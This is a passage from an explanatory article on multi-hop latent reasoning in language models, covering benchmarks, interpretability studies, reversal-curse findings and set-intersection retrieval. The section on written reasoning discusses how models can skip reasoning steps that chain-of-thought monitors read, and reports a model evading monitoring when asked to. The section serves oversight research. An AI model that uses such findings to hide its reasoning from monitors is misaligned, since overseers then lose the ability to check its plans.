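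Numbers connect otherwise unrelated facts, so a model is unlikely to have learned a direct link between Pushkin and goldenrod. Greenblatt also chose question patterns with many possible answers, so that always giving the most common one would score below 5%. These safeguards are less direct than searching billions of documents, but they allow questions with three or four steps, which SOCRATES doesn't have.

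The models had to answer immediately. In some runs, the numbers from 1 to 300 followed the question in the prompt. These "filler tokens" contain no information about the answer, but the model can compute while processing them.

| Model | Two steps | Two steps with filler | Three steps | Three steps with filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 17% | 31% | 5% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46% | 60% | 18% | 34% |

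GPT-4, released in 2023, answered 9.7% of two-step questions and 3.9% of three-step questions correctly. Every model scored at or near chance on four-step questions. Repeating the question several times and counting to 300 helped about equally.

These scores measure accuracy, so a wrong answer may reflect a missing fact rather than a failure to combine facts. Missing facts hardly affect the score of Claude Opus 4.5, which answered 99.7% of the single steps correctly, and 96.8% of the full questions when it could reason in writing. An older model such as GPT-4 may have lacked more of the facts, in which case its low score exaggerates how often it failed to combine the facts it had.

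Scores also depend on which facts the questions use. When Greenblatt restricted the two-step questions to facts he considered better known, Opus 4's score rose from 31% to 52%, but Gemini 3 Pro's fell from 60% to 53%. He could not fully explain the fall, but his best guess was that Gemini is unusually good at recalling award winners, which the restricted set left out.

The Gemini results are less certain because Gemini 3 Pro has no setting that turns reasoning off. Greenblatt wrote the beginning of each reply himself so that the model would go straight to the answer, and he counted any reply that came back with reasoning as wrong. The model might still have reasoned in text that the service didn't return. Greenblatt put the chance that this had significantly inflated the scores at a bit less than 10%. Gemini's failure on the four-step questions supports his estimate, since hidden reasoning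 should have made them easy. So does his limit of 20 tokens (short pieces of text) per reply, which left little room to reason. The unusual setup could also have made Gemini do worse.

Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, confirmed the effect of filler on two models with public weights, which outside researchers can inspect. When the task was to give the last letter of the name of a state's capital, filler raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy from 61% to 70% and Kimi K2's from 69% to 75%. Filler helped only when it came after the question. When the task was to add two recalled numbers, DeepSeek V3 improved only from 21% to 24%. When it got the sum wrong, Brauer and colleagues could usually detect both numbers in its internal activity but not their total, so it had usually recalled both facts but failed to combine them.

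Greenblatt also used his results to judge a January 2023 forecast by the AI researcher Leo Gao, who predicted that language models would continue to struggle to combine facts without written reasoning. Gao turned this into two questions on Manifold, a prediction market, about what models would be able to do by 2026. The first concerned the sum of uranium's atomic number and the age at which the mathematician Leonhard Euler died (92 + 76 = 168). Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro each answered correctly in all 128 attempts.

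The second question asked for the element whose atomic number is Euler's age at death plus the number of faces on a cube (76 + 6 = 82, lead). Gemini 3 Pro got this right 80% of the time with filler and 20% without, while Opus 4 and Opus 4.5 failed every time. Greenblatt concluded that Gao had been wrong about both questions. This is clear for the first but more debatable for the second, because only Gemini succeeded, and not every time. Gemini's prompt also contained 20 worked examples, which Greenblatt acknowledged the market probably wasn't meant to allow, although he found that a longer opening to the model's reply could also keep it from reasoning on this question.

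The two questions also test different abilities. The model can answer the first by recalling two numbers independently and adding them, but for the second it has to use the sum to look up another fact. On larger sets of similar questions, Opus 4.5 scored 85.7% on the first kind and 7.3% on the second, while Gemini 3 Pro scored 89.0% and 36.0%.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released later in 2026, can handle longer chains of facts. An informal test compared it with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol on 24 prompts, each run at least 20 times, and OpenAI's interface reported no written reasoning in any run. One group of prompts described a capital city whose airport is named after an inventor, and asked for the element whose atomic number equals the number of letters in the inventor's surname. Each version of the prompt described the city less directly than the last.

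| How the question identifies the city | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Belgrade | 100% | 30% |
| The national capital furthest downstream on the Danube | 70% | 0% |
| The same, but the Danube is "the longest river flowing through Ulm" | 62% | 4% |
| The same, but Ulm is "the birth city of Albert Einstein" | 20% | 0% |

Astra's accuracy falls with each added step, and it still fails on the longest chains most of the time, but it can handle much longer chains than Sol. The percentages are rough because they come from a handful of similar prompts, with no separate check that the models knew every fact. Guessing is also easier here than in Greenblatt's test, because most surnames have between four and nine letters, which leaves only six likely elements.

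### Two checks before a failure counts

Answering a sub-question correctly once doesn't prove that a model reliably knows the fact. It may have been lucky, or it may know the fact only in one wording. *Composition Collapse* (Yu, Xing and colleagues, 2026) therefore counts a wrong answer as a failure to combine facts only if the model passes two checks. First, it must correctly answer four different wordings of a question about each fact. Second, it must correctly answer each sub-question of the full question. For a question that uses eight facts, the model must give 40 correct answers before a wrong answer to the full question counts.

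Using both checks instead of only the second lowered the measured failure rate by 2.5 to 9.8 percentage points, depending on the model. This suggests that part of the compositionality gap measured in earlier studies was due to unreliable knowledge of the individual facts.

The benchmark has 390 questions about the dates of historical events, built from a pool of 79 facts. Yu and colleagues call the number of facts in a question its depth, but most of the questions aren't nested. At depth 2, the model must identify which of two events came first. Deeper questions require it to put events in order, identify which event came before or after another, or pick the event that falls between two others. The results are therefore better evidence of how well models compare several dates than of how well they follow a chain from one fact to the next.

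The models have 7 to 13 billion parameters, which puts them far below the frontier of 2026. They could also write one to four sentences of reasoning before answering, so even the standard results aren't about latent reasoning. The results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct were:

| Facts in the question | Questions that passed both checks | Answered wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 | 3 (12%) |
| 4 | 53 | 37 (70%) |
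| 6 | 38 | 30 (79%) |
| 8 | 37 | 30 (81%) |

The last three rows also include questions with 7, 9 and 11 facts respectively, so they don't cleanly separate questions by depth. With so few questions, a difference of a few points between rows could be chance, but the jump from two facts to four is too large for that.

When a question required combining two facts, the newer Qwen3-8B got all 17 qualifying questions right, while DeepHermes-3-8B got 9 of 19 wrong. Yu and colleagues treat this contrast as their clearest evidence that models with similar knowledge can differ greatly in how well they combine it. Random guessing would also get about half of these questions wrong, so DeepHermes did no better than chance. Seventeen questions are too few to show that Qwen3 never fails, but it also made no errors on a separate set of 360 short questions. On a harder set that included scientific facts,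 it failed 21 of 100.

Putting events in order was the hardest task. With four events, Qwen3 failed 13 of 14 ordering questions, compared with 5 of 13 questions about what came before or after an event and 7 of 17 about what came between two events. Some of this difference comes from the format, because four events have 24 possible orders and an answer with only two events swapped gets no credit.

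Longer written reasoning removed most of the failures. When Yu and colleagues turned on Qwen3's thinking mode, which allows up to about 16,000 tokens of reasoning, the model corrected 23 of 32 earlier failures. Its failure rate fell from 57% to 29% on questions with four facts, from 92% to 23% on questions with eight, and to 4% on ordering questions.

On questions about what came before or after an event, however, Qwen3 still failed 53% of the time in thinking mode. Flawed questions may be partly responsible. Yu and colleagues give the example "Which of these events happened after the signing of the Magna Carta?" The charter dates from 1215, and two of the four options, the Black Death and the invention of the printing press, came later. Their example of an interval question has the same problem. It asks what happened between 1918 and 1969 and is supposed to have one correct option, but both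 the discovery of penicillin (1928) and the Cuban Missile Crisis (1962) fit. If the gold answer contains only one of the two, the model cannot work out which one to choose by reasoning.

Yu and colleagues re-examined 251 failures from their two additional question sets. They classified 181 (72%) as real failures to combine facts and 70 (28%) as problems with scoring or format. In 88 of the 181, the model confused the order of events or the limits of an interval. In the rest, it gave the wrong type of answer (31), refused to answer (27), lost track of one of the facts (25) or attached a fact to the wrong event (10).

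The 72% is probably too high, because three of the five examples they give of real failures have faulty gold answers:

- Asked what happened after Sputnik 1 but before the moon landing, Qwen3 answered Yuri Gagarin's flight. That was in 1961, so the answer is correct, but the gold answer is the Cuban Missile Crisis.
- The gold answer to a question about an event between the end of the First World War and the invention of the light bulb is the French Revolution, which happened before both.
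- One question asks whether the California Gold Rush or the Louisiana Purchase happened before the Panama Canal. Both did, but the gold answer is only the Gold Rush.

The automatic grading has a similar bias. A language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, decided whether each answer matched the gold answer. One author also graded 225 answers by hand, and Gemini had accepted only 57% of those the author considered correct. Among answers from Qwen2.5, that share was only 24%. The sample deliberately included many borderline answers, so these rates don't apply to the whole benchmark. Still, they suggest that the failure rates in the table, which are for the same Qwen2.5 model, are too high by an unknown amount.

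Yu and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5 on questions with two and four facts, rewarding it for correct final answers. Its failure rate on four facts dropped from 70% to 25%, while its knowledge of the individual facts barely changed. On eight facts, the failure rate dropped only from 81% to 74%, but it fell to 36% in another training run that included eight-fact questions. These results suggest that small models can learn to combine more facts without learning new ones, but only up to about the number they are trained on. However, the training sets for these two runs had 120 and 300 questions, exactly as many as the benchmark contains with those numbers of facts. Qwen2.5 may therefore have been trained on the questions it was later tested on, in which case the improvement could come from memorising the answers.

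## Why is chaining facts hard inside a language model?

A model that fails a nested question when it must answer immediately will often get it right if it can first write out the answer to the inner question. This is probably because of how transformers, the neural networks behind nearly all current language models, process text.

A transformer divides text into tokens and represents each one as a vector, a list of numbers. A stack of layers then updates these vectors in order. In each layer, an operation called attention copies information from earlier tokens to later ones, then a feed-forward network transforms each token's vector separately. Models seem to store much of their factual knowledge in the feed-forward networks. Each layer normally has its own weights, and information moves only up the stack, so a result from layer 20 can't reach layer 10.

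### One question, layer by layer

Take the prompt "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is". If a model combines the two facts internally, we would expect three stages:

1. In the lower layers, the vector for the last token of "Superstition" comes to represent the song's singer, Stevie Wonder, who is the bridge entity.
2. In the middle layers, attention copies this information to the last token, "is", where the model has to produce the answer.
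3. In the upper layers, the model looks up Wonder's mother, Lula Hardaway.

Suppose a model has 32 layers and stores the fact about Wonder's mother in layers 12 to 18. If it identifies Wonder by layer 10, it can still use those layers. If it identifies him only at layer 20, layers 12 to 18 have already run, and the remaining 12 layers don't contain the fact. The model can solve this problem by writing "Stevie Wonder", because it then processes the name as new input, starting at layer 1.

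Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, looked for signs of both lookups in three LLaMA 2 models, using 45,595 prompts of 52 types. For the first lookup, they took the vector at the end of "Superstition" and calculated how strongly it predicted "Stevie" as the next token. They then repeated the calculation with a song by another singer, such as "Thriller". At the best layer, the bridge entity scored higher with the original song than with the replacement in 71% of cases for the 7-billion-parameter model and 78% for the 70-billion-parameter model, where chance is 50%.

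To test the second lookup, they nudged the same vector in the direction that most increased the score for "Stevie". If the model was using the bridge entity, its answer should have moved closer to the one it gives for "The mother of Stevie Wonder is". This happened for 64% of prompts in the smallest model and 61% in the largest, so only the first lookup improved with size.

Both tests succeeded on 46% of prompts in the 7-billion-parameter model. Yang and colleagues compare this with a chance rate of 25% and call the evidence moderate. The evidence is weaker than that comparison suggests, because two unrelated tests with success rates of 71% and 64% would both succeed about 45% of the time. The tests also count a tiny change the same as a large one, and they don't check whether the model's answer was correct. But some types of question gave much clearer results. For prompts about the president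 of the country with a given national anthem, each test succeeded more than 80% of the time in all three models.

### When the bridge entity comes too late

In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) measured when each stage happens. A typical prompt was "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", which requires the model to identify John Lennon and then Yoko Ono. They excluded prompts that a model could still complete correctly without the equivalent of "Imagine" or "the performer of". Among the wrong answers, they kept only those where the model knew both facts separately.

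They inserted each vector into a second prompt designed to make the model describe what the vector represented. If the model then wrote "John Lennon", they counted the bridge entity as found. To see when information moved to the last token, they mainly blocked attention from the song title to that token, seven layers at a time, and checked whether the output changed. Each cell below gives the average layer for questions the model got right, then for those it got wrong.

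| Model | Layers | Bridge entity found | Information moves | Correct answer found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 7B | 32 | 8.9 / 9.1 | 12.8 / 8.1 | 16.2 / 17.5 |
| LLaMA 2 13B | 40 | 7.7 / 7.4 | 15.5 / 17.0 | 16.9 / 16.9 |
| LLaMA 3 8B | 32 | 8.9 / 11.9 | 10.2 / 7.5 | 13.5 / 17.2 |
| LLaMA 3 70B | 80 | 27.1 / 29.2 | 29.1 / 20.1 | 30.7 / 35.9 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 32 | 5.4 / 4.9 | 11.9 / 8.1 | 14.1 / 13.6 |
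| Pythia 12B | 36 | 5.0 / 6.3 | 11.2 / 9.3 | 13.5 / 17.2 |

The LLaMA 3 rows fit the timing explanation well. When the 8B model was right, the bridge entity appeared at about layer 9, the information moved at about layer 10, and the answer appeared at about layer 14. When it was wrong, the information moved at about layer 7, before the bridge entity appeared at about layer 12.

The other rows are less convincing. In LLaMA 2 13B and Pythia 6.9B, the bridge entity appeared slightly earlier in the failures. The test for movement was also looser for failures, where any change in the output counted. For successes, the answer had to change from correct to incorrect. This difference alone could make the information seem to move earlier in the failures.

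Stronger evidence comes from an intervention called back-patching. The researchers ran the model on a prompt and saved a vector from a later layer. They then ran the same prompt again and inserted that vector at an earlier layer, so that the layers in between could process it. This corrected 32–66% of the failures, depending on the model and the token.

That range is an upper limit because a question counted as corrected if back-patching worked for any pair of layers. A 32-layer model has 496 such pairs, so some successes may be luck. But in LLaMA 2 13B, patching the last token worked best from upper layers into lower ones, which the timing explanation predicts and luck wouldn't explain. Biran and colleagues treat back-patching as a way to analyse models, since no one knows in advance which pair will work.

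Timing can only explain failures where the model takes the two-step route, and it may not always do so. Khandelwal and Pavlick examined correct answers from a Llama 3 model with 3 billion parameters. When the model translated a word's opposite into Spanish, they could detect the English opposite in its middle layers. When it gave the birth year of a film's director, they did not detect the director. The model may have learned to go directly from film to year, although their method could have missed the director.

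### Teaching models invented facts

It is hard to know which combinations of real facts a model saw in training. Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Owain Evans avoided this problem in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* by inventing the facts. They fine-tuned four models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on pairs such as "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing". For 450 pairs, the training data also included the combined question, "In which city was Russ's spouse born?" They then tested the models on the combined questions for another 243 pairs.

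All four models learned the individual facts and did well on questions combining them when they could reason in writing. Without written reasoning, they scored no better than chance. In the two models where the researchers could measure it, the correct city was no more probable than a random one.

The order in which a model stores facts can't fully explain this result. If the model stored them in random layers, about half of the pairs would be in the right order, and it should have answered roughly half of the questions correctly. The researchers then forced the right order in Llama 3 8B by training the first facts into layers 0–12 and the second facts into layers 12–24, but accuracy stayed at chance. They also rewarded the model for representing the bridge entity at layer 10. It learned to do this for the training questions but not for new ones.

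The models could sometimes combine two invented facts if both had appeared in the same training document or if both were in the prompt. Neither case requires two separate lookups in the weights, because the model can learn to associate Russ directly with Showing from a shared document, or use attention to find both facts in the prompt.

Llama 3 8B did better when only the first fact was invented. For example, after learning that the fictional Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favourite programming language is Scala, it might be asked who created her favourite language (Martin Odersky). Across 17 sets of invented facts, it knew over 99% of the invented facts and about 65% of the real ones. It correctly answered about 20% of the combined questions, or roughly three in ten of those for which it knew both facts. No training text could have linked a fictional person to the answer, so this is good evidence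 of latent reasoning.

Balesni and colleagues suggest that these failures occur because a model represents the same entity differently as an output and as an input. A model trained on "Russ is married to Hay" learns to produce a vector that makes it write "Hay". But when it learns where Hay was born, it starts from the vector it forms when it reads "Hay". If the two vectors are too different, the model may complete the first lookup but be unable to use the result in the second. The researchers could not explain why a real second fact helped, but experiments on small models suggest a reason.

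### Why the model needs a second copy of a fact

In *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024) trained an eight-layer transformer from scratch on 2,000 made-up entities with 20 facts each. The model saw all 40,000 facts individually. It also saw many two-step combinations of them, but 2,000 of the facts (5%) never appeared in a combination.

After about 14,000 training steps, the model had memorised its training data but had never correctly answered more than 9.2% of new combinations from the 95% set. With about 50 times as much training, it answered nearly all of them correctly. Researchers call this late change from memorising to generalising "grokking". On combinations of the other 2,000 facts, the model still scored zero after 2 million steps.

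Wang and colleagues traced the computation and found that layers up to 5 retrieved the first fact, while layers 5 to 8 retrieved the second. The upper layers can't use facts stored below them, so they need their own copy of any fact that serves as the second step. Training encourages the model to store that copy only if the fact appears as a second step in the training data. The 2,000 held-back facts never appeared as a second step, so the upper layers didn't contain them.

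The number of facts to store also explains why the model eventually stopped relying on memorised combinations. Memorising everything in the training data means storing 40,000 individual facts and 273,600 combinations, or 313,600 facts in total. Storing each individual fact twice takes at most 80,000. Training penalised large weights, which gradually favours the solution that stores less.

In a separate experiment, the same type of model learned to compare two entities, for example by age, and could do this even with facts it had only seen individually. The lower layers retrieved both ages in parallel and the upper layers compared them, so one copy of each fact was enough. Chaining can't work this way because the second lookup depends on the result of the first.

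Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, repeated the chaining experiment and tested held-back facts separately in each step. The model could use a held-back fact as the first step but not the second. They found that when the model answers a question about a single fact, the lower layers find the answer and the upper layers only convert it into output. Seeing a fact individually therefore doesn't teach the upper layers to look it up.

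This difference could explain the result with Scala, where the invented fact came first and the real one second. Llama's original training data probably mentioned well-known things like Scala indirectly in many ways, so the model's upper layers may already have contained usable copies of the real facts. Reversing the order, with a real fact first and an invented one second, could test this, but Balesni and colleagues did not try it.

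### Changing the training data or the architecture

In *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, Yannis Karmim and colleagues invented 100,000 people, gave each a friend and an enemy, and trained small models on their biographies. For some of these people, they also included two-step statements, which combine two facts, and tested nine mixes of formats. With the best mix, a GPT-2 model correctly answered 76% of two-step questions about these people, even though fine-tuning had not included those questions. For people who appeared only in ordinary biographies, accuracy never exceeded 2% with any mix.

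The researchers suspect that the model reached 76% by learning associations about particular people, and the result doesn't show that it learned a general way to combine facts. On their own, statements that named the bridge entity left accuracy at 2%, while statements that omitted it raised accuracy to 54% in ordinary sentences and 71% in a database-like format. Accuracy on three-step questions stayed at chance, even for people who appeared in the two-step statements.

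Karmim and colleagues conclude that a model can only combine facts about entities it has already seen in combinations. In *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers*, Davide and Leonardo Venuto report an exception. They trained an ordinary transformer on a smaller version of Wang and colleagues' task and showed it every fact a second time with a meaningless token added. The token moved the fact's relation to the position that the second relation has in a two-step question. The model eventually answered all the test questions about held-back facts correctly, even though those facts had never appeared in a combination.

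The Venutos then removed parts of the training data to see which mattered. When only the held-back facts had the new format, the model could not combine them. When it saw no two-step examples at all, it could not combine any facts. So the model had to learn chaining from some examples, and it could then chain other facts in the same format. It is unclear how to do the same with ordinary text, where the second relation has no fixed position.

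Another solution is a looped transformer, which runs the same layers more than once so that both steps can use a single copy of a fact. Zhang and colleagues built one by making the top four layers share their weights with the bottom four. The ordinary model stayed near chance whenever the second fact was held back. The looped model reached 97% when only the second fact was held back and 84% when both were. On natural-language questions built from Wikidata, it reached 79% and 66%.

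The looped model also supports Balesni and colleagues' explanation. Zhang and colleagues compared the bridge entity's vector at layer 5, when the model processes a two-step question, with its vector at layer 1, when the model reads the entity's name. On a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated, the similarity was about 0 in the ordinary model and 0.81 in the looped one.

### A proven limit for a single layer

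Unlike the experiments, which show what particular models learned, a mathematical proof can show what no amount of training could achieve. *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture* (Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou, 2024) proves such a limit for a transformer with one layer. The facts needed for the task are in the prompt, which lists the mothers of n people, then the professions of n people, and then asks for the profession of John's mother.

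Let H be the number of attention heads, which are attention operations running in parallel. Each head outputs d numbers with a precision of p bits. The layer cannot answer every such question correctly if

H(d + 1)p < n log₂ n

If R is the right side minus the left, the probability of a wrong answer is at least R / (3n log₂ n), averaged over random facts and questions.

One layer has to gather all its information at once. When it collects information about professions, the fact that John's mother is Helen is not yet available, so it would need the whole list of professions. Describing n professions with n possible values each takes n log₂ n bits, but the attention heads can carry only H(d + 1)p bits from that part of the prompt.

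For example, 8 heads with 64 numbers each and 16-bit precision can carry 8 × 65 × 16 = 8,320 bits.

| n | n log₂ n | R | Minimum error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 4,608 | below 0 | no limit proved |
| 1,024 | 10,240 | 1,920 | 6% |
| 4,096 | 49,152 | 40,832 | 28% |

The guaranteed minimum error rate never exceeds one third, however long the lists are. For a larger layer with 96 heads of 128 numbers each, the limit applies only when each list has more than about 14,000 entries.

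A second layer avoids the problem. The first layer can find Helen, and the second can then look up only her profession, which takes 10 bits when n is 1,024. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that their result doesn't hold for multiple layers. They also point out that the proof doesn't depend on chaining. It would apply equally to a list of birthplaces followed by "where was Einstein born?", if the answer has to appear at the last token.

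*Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer* (2024) proves a limit for models with L layers, but on a harder task, L-sequential function composition, which depends on the number of layers. This limit doesn't imply that an 80-layer model must fail a two-step question. Peng and colleagues also argue that no fixed number of layers is enough for arbitrarily long chains, but their argument relies on an unproven conjecture about computer memory and applies only to chains that grow with the length of the prompt.

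### A limit of the architecture or a lack of training?

An ordinary transformer can chain two facts without writing out the intermediate step, as the Venutos' model and the Scala experiment show. But its architecture makes this inefficient, because the model needs a second copy of each fact that it might use as a second step. The training data determines which facts get a second copy. A looped model needs much less exposure to facts used as second steps, which suggests that both the architecture and the training data contribute to the failures.

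The results on real models also suggest that a shortage of layers is only part of the problem. On the SOCRATES questions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o did far better when the bridge entity was a country than when it was a year, even though each model had the same number of layers in both cases. Training exposure could explain the difference, but the models might also identify countries in earlier layers than years. In other tests, filler tokens improved accuracy without adding layers.

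The number of layers should matter more for longer chains, because each lookup has to finish before the next can start, and each may need its own copy of the facts. This fits the drop in accuracy with every added step, even in GPT-6 Astra. But the experiments that separate the possible causes used small models, mostly on artificial data, so they can't show whether the latest models improved because of more layers, different training data or something else.

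### What a model can leave out of its written reasoning

The same question matters to people who monitor AI systems by reading their written reasoning. A model that could not combine even two facts without writing would probably have to write down the steps of any complicated harmful plan, and a monitor could detect them. Balesni and colleagues chose their test partly for this reason. Their first experiment, with two invented facts, would have been reassuring by itself, but the Scala experiment showed that models can sometimes skip the written step.

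They warn against using such trivia questions to judge how well monitoring will work, because an agent planning something harmful may have the relevant facts in its prompt, where models combine facts more easily. They recommend testing monitoring directly, by having agents attempt harmful tasks while another model reads the agents' reasoning.

This concern already applies to current models. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's in tests where it was explicitly asked to evade monitoring. OpenAI says this is because Astra has more control over what it writes on simpler tasks and can solve problems with fewer written steps. A monitor that worked on Sol may therefore miss steps that Astra doesn't write down. Astra still seems to have difficulty hiding the reasoning it needs for complex tasks.

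## Why do questions with several conditions fail even when the evidence is at hand?

A system can look up both conditions of an intersection question at once, so it avoids the ordering problem that makes nested questions hard. But it needs a complete list for each condition. To find the Spielberg films with Tom Hanks, it can list every Spielberg film and every Hanks film, then keep the titles on both lists. It will miss a correct film if either list leaves it out.

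### How missing members compound

The earlier table of six films has four Spielberg films and four Hanks films, and only *Saving Private Ryan* and *The Terminal* are both. If a system's list of Spielberg films lacks *Saving Private Ryan* and its list of Hanks films lacks *The Terminal*, each list is only one film short. But the lists have no title in common, so the system returns nothing.

The loss is usually less extreme. If a system finds each member of a set with probability p, and its misses are independent, it finds a member common to k sets with probability pᵏ.

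| Share of each set found | Two conditions | Three conditions |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 81% | 73% |
| 70% | 49% | 34% |
| 50% | 25% | 13% |

In practice, the misses are probably not independent, because an obscure film is likely to be missing from both lists. If each list has 70% of the films that meet both conditions, the system finds 70% of them when both lists lack the same films, but only 40% when no film is missing from both.

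A system can also list one set and then check each member against the second condition. If it finds 70% of Spielberg's films and correctly recognises Hanks in 95% of those he stars in, it finds about 67% of the answers. This works better than making two lists as long as checking is more reliable than listing. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) compares listing and checking by giving models a list of words and asking them either to pick out every word that meets a condition or to consider one word at a time. It reports that models silently omit members when they write out the whole set.

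### From a property back to its entities

Listing a set from memory is also difficult because the model has to go from a property back to the entities that have it. A text about a film may give the title first and then the director, but the model is given the director and has to list the titles.

In 2023, recalling facts in reverse seemed to be a basic weakness of language models. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) reported in *The Reversal Curse* that models trained on "A is B" fail to learn "B is A". According to *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024), they used invented celebrities so that the models' earlier training couldn't help. One training sentence introduced Daphne Barrington as the director of "A Journey Through Time", but a model that learns this sentence may still be unable to name the film's director.

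Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues argued in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024) that even training on the entire internet wouldn't solve the problem, because a few things get most of the mentions and a rarely mentioned fact may appear in only one order. To solve it, they trained models on each text a second time with the word order reversed but names kept intact, which greatly improved performance on reversed questions.

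*Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) analyzes a simplified model in which the weights that lead from names to descriptions are separate from those that lead from descriptions to names. It proves that training only on the first direction leaves the second set of weights at zero, so the correct name scores no higher than any wrong one.

The effect is much smaller in recent large models. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. Without thinking, GPT-5 correctly answered 82.9% of direct questions and 74% of reverse questions about facts it had stored. Thinking reduced the gap from 9 points to 2. On multiple-choice questions, the reverse direction was no harder for any of the 13 models. The models therefore seem to store the link between the two entities but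 have more trouble producing the name when the question is reversed.

The problem is harder to fix for newly learned facts. *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute* (2026) found that reasoning helped models reverse facts they had just learned in training, but less than having the facts in the prompt. In successful attempts, the model replaced one backward lookup with several forward ones, in which it generated a candidate answer, recalled that candidate's description and compared it with the question.

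Calderon and colleagues asked for one entity at a time, but an intersection question needs every entity that meets its conditions, including the obscure ones. Again without thinking, Gemini 3 Pro could recall 84.6% of the facts it had stored from the most-read Wikipedia pages but only 63.3% of those from the least-read. A list from memory will therefore tend to leave out lesser-known entities.

### QAMPARI and QUEST

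A system that can search documents doesn't have to remember every answer, but it still has to find them all. *QAMPARI* (Amouyal, Wolfson and colleagues, 2022) has 2,000 test and development questions, each with at least five answers spread over many Wikipedia passages. Of these, 400 are intersections, such as "What movies were produced and directed by Clint Eastwood?" The best system had an F1 of 32.8, and systems returned more than 80% of the answers on only 31.2% of test questions.

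Retrieval for QAMPARI was still incomplete in 2026. *RVR* (Qian, Chen and Choi, 2026) searches once, has a model verify the passages, then searches again with the verified passages added to the query so that the retriever looks for what is missing. With 100 passages retrieved, its best version found 68.7% of the answers but the complete set for only 33.7% of questions. Two openly available search agents did worse, although one made about 15 searches per question.

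Shi, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *SPADER*, attribute such results partly to agents stopping once they have found the well-known answers. During training, they gave agents a larger reward for answers that few parallel attempts had found. The highest F1 scores, from two differently trained versions of the agent, were 39.4 on QAMPARI and 13.1 on QUEST, another benchmark. The underlying models had only 8 billion parameters, so these scores are weak evidence about the best agents of 2026.

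Most QAMPARI questions have only one condition or are nested, so these scores mainly show how incomplete a single list is. BrowseComp, a test for web-search agents, also has questions that combine conditions, but each requires only one answer, so it doesn't measure how incomplete lists are.

*QUEST* (Malaviya, Shaw and colleagues, 2023) focuses on set operations, with 3,357 queries made by combining Wikipedia categories, such as "1991 Novels set in Iceland" and "Orchids of Indonesia and Malaysia but not Thailand". For an intersection of two categories, each had to contain more than 50 entities, and the two had to share between 2 and 20. A system that returns one whole category therefore has a precision below 40%, and sometimes below 4%. Malaviya and colleagues found that wrong results often came from ignoring one of the conditions, as QUINT and AQQU did on ComQA.

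*Reproducing Complex Set-Compositional Information Retrieval* (Degenhart, Timman and colleagues, 2026) retested QUEST with newer retrievers. The best two found about 42% of the correct documents in their top 100 results. One of these, LogiCol, was trained specifically to follow logical operators. Its ranking score, on a scale from 0 to 1, was still only 0.12 on queries with two conditions that both had to hold, compared with 0.39 on queries with one condition.

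The researchers then built LIMIT+, in which invented people have lists of things they like. General knowledge doesn't help, because nothing connects a liking for bagels with a liking for pumpkin seeds. LogiCol found less than 2% of the correct documents for queries that combined conditions, while BM25, an old method that matches words, found 84%. LogiCol's success on QUEST must have depended heavily on associations between topics.

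Judging the documents was much easier than finding them. Degenhart and colleagues gave a language model, GPT-OSS-120B, all the correct documents plus ten wrong ones, and had it grade each document separately. Its ranking score for the top five places was 0.89 on QUEST and 0.97 on LIMIT+. They concluded that retrieval was the bottleneck. Their test makes judging look easier than it would be in practice, since five of the ten wrong documents came from the bottom of BM25's ranking. The model still did much better than chance on QUEST, where a query has about ten answers on average and a random order would fill only about half of the top five places correctly.

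In both datasets, a single document contains the evidence for every condition. An article about a novel, for example, can give both its year and its setting. The task is different when one document shows that an entity meets the first condition and another shows that it meets the second.

### QO-Bench: two conditions in different articles

QO-Bench, a benchmark from June 2026, tests this with 785 questions about 22,984 financial news articles. Its gold answers come from records of corporate events, which list the firm, the type of event, the date and, for takeovers, the firm's role. The eight event types include takeover announcements, takeover completions, stock market listings and changes of chief executive.

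The researchers took the events from a commercial database and kept an event only if three language models agreed that an article reported it, which left 614 events. Human experts checked a sample of 221 matches between events and articles and confirmed 94.1% of them. A program then filled in 18 question templates and computed each gold answer from the records.

One template asks which firms bought others in two different years, such as 2012 and 2022. These invented records show what the question demands:

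| Firm | Event | Year | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | Takeover announced | 2012 | Buyer |
| Birch | Takeover announced | 2012 | Buyer |
| Cedar | Takeover announced | 2012 | Target |
| Alder | Takeover announced | 2022 | Buyer |
| Cedar | Takeover announced | 2022 | Buyer |
| Dogwood | Takeover announced | 2022 | Buyer |

1. Buyers in 2012: {Alder, Birch}
2. Buyers in 2022: {Alder, Cedar, Dogwood}
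3. Firms in both sets: {Alder}

Cedar has an event in both years, but in 2012 another firm was buying it, so a system that ignores which firm was the buyer will wrongly include it. The last step is a single operation in a database, but with articles the system has to recognize that two reports written ten years apart are about the same firm, and a search that finds one may not lead to the other.

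The researchers compared these systems:

- **Supplied passages.** The model receives the passages that support the gold answer. This was meant to show how well it could do with perfect retrieval.
- **RAG.** The model receives the 30 highest-ranked passages.
- **Repeated search.** The model can search up to five times before answering.
- **GraphRAG.** A model extracts entities and relations from the articles, groups them and summarises each group. The local version starts from entities in the question, and the global version uses the summaries of the whole collection.
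- **Extraction to SQL.** A model reads every article in advance and enters its events in a database, which the system then queries.

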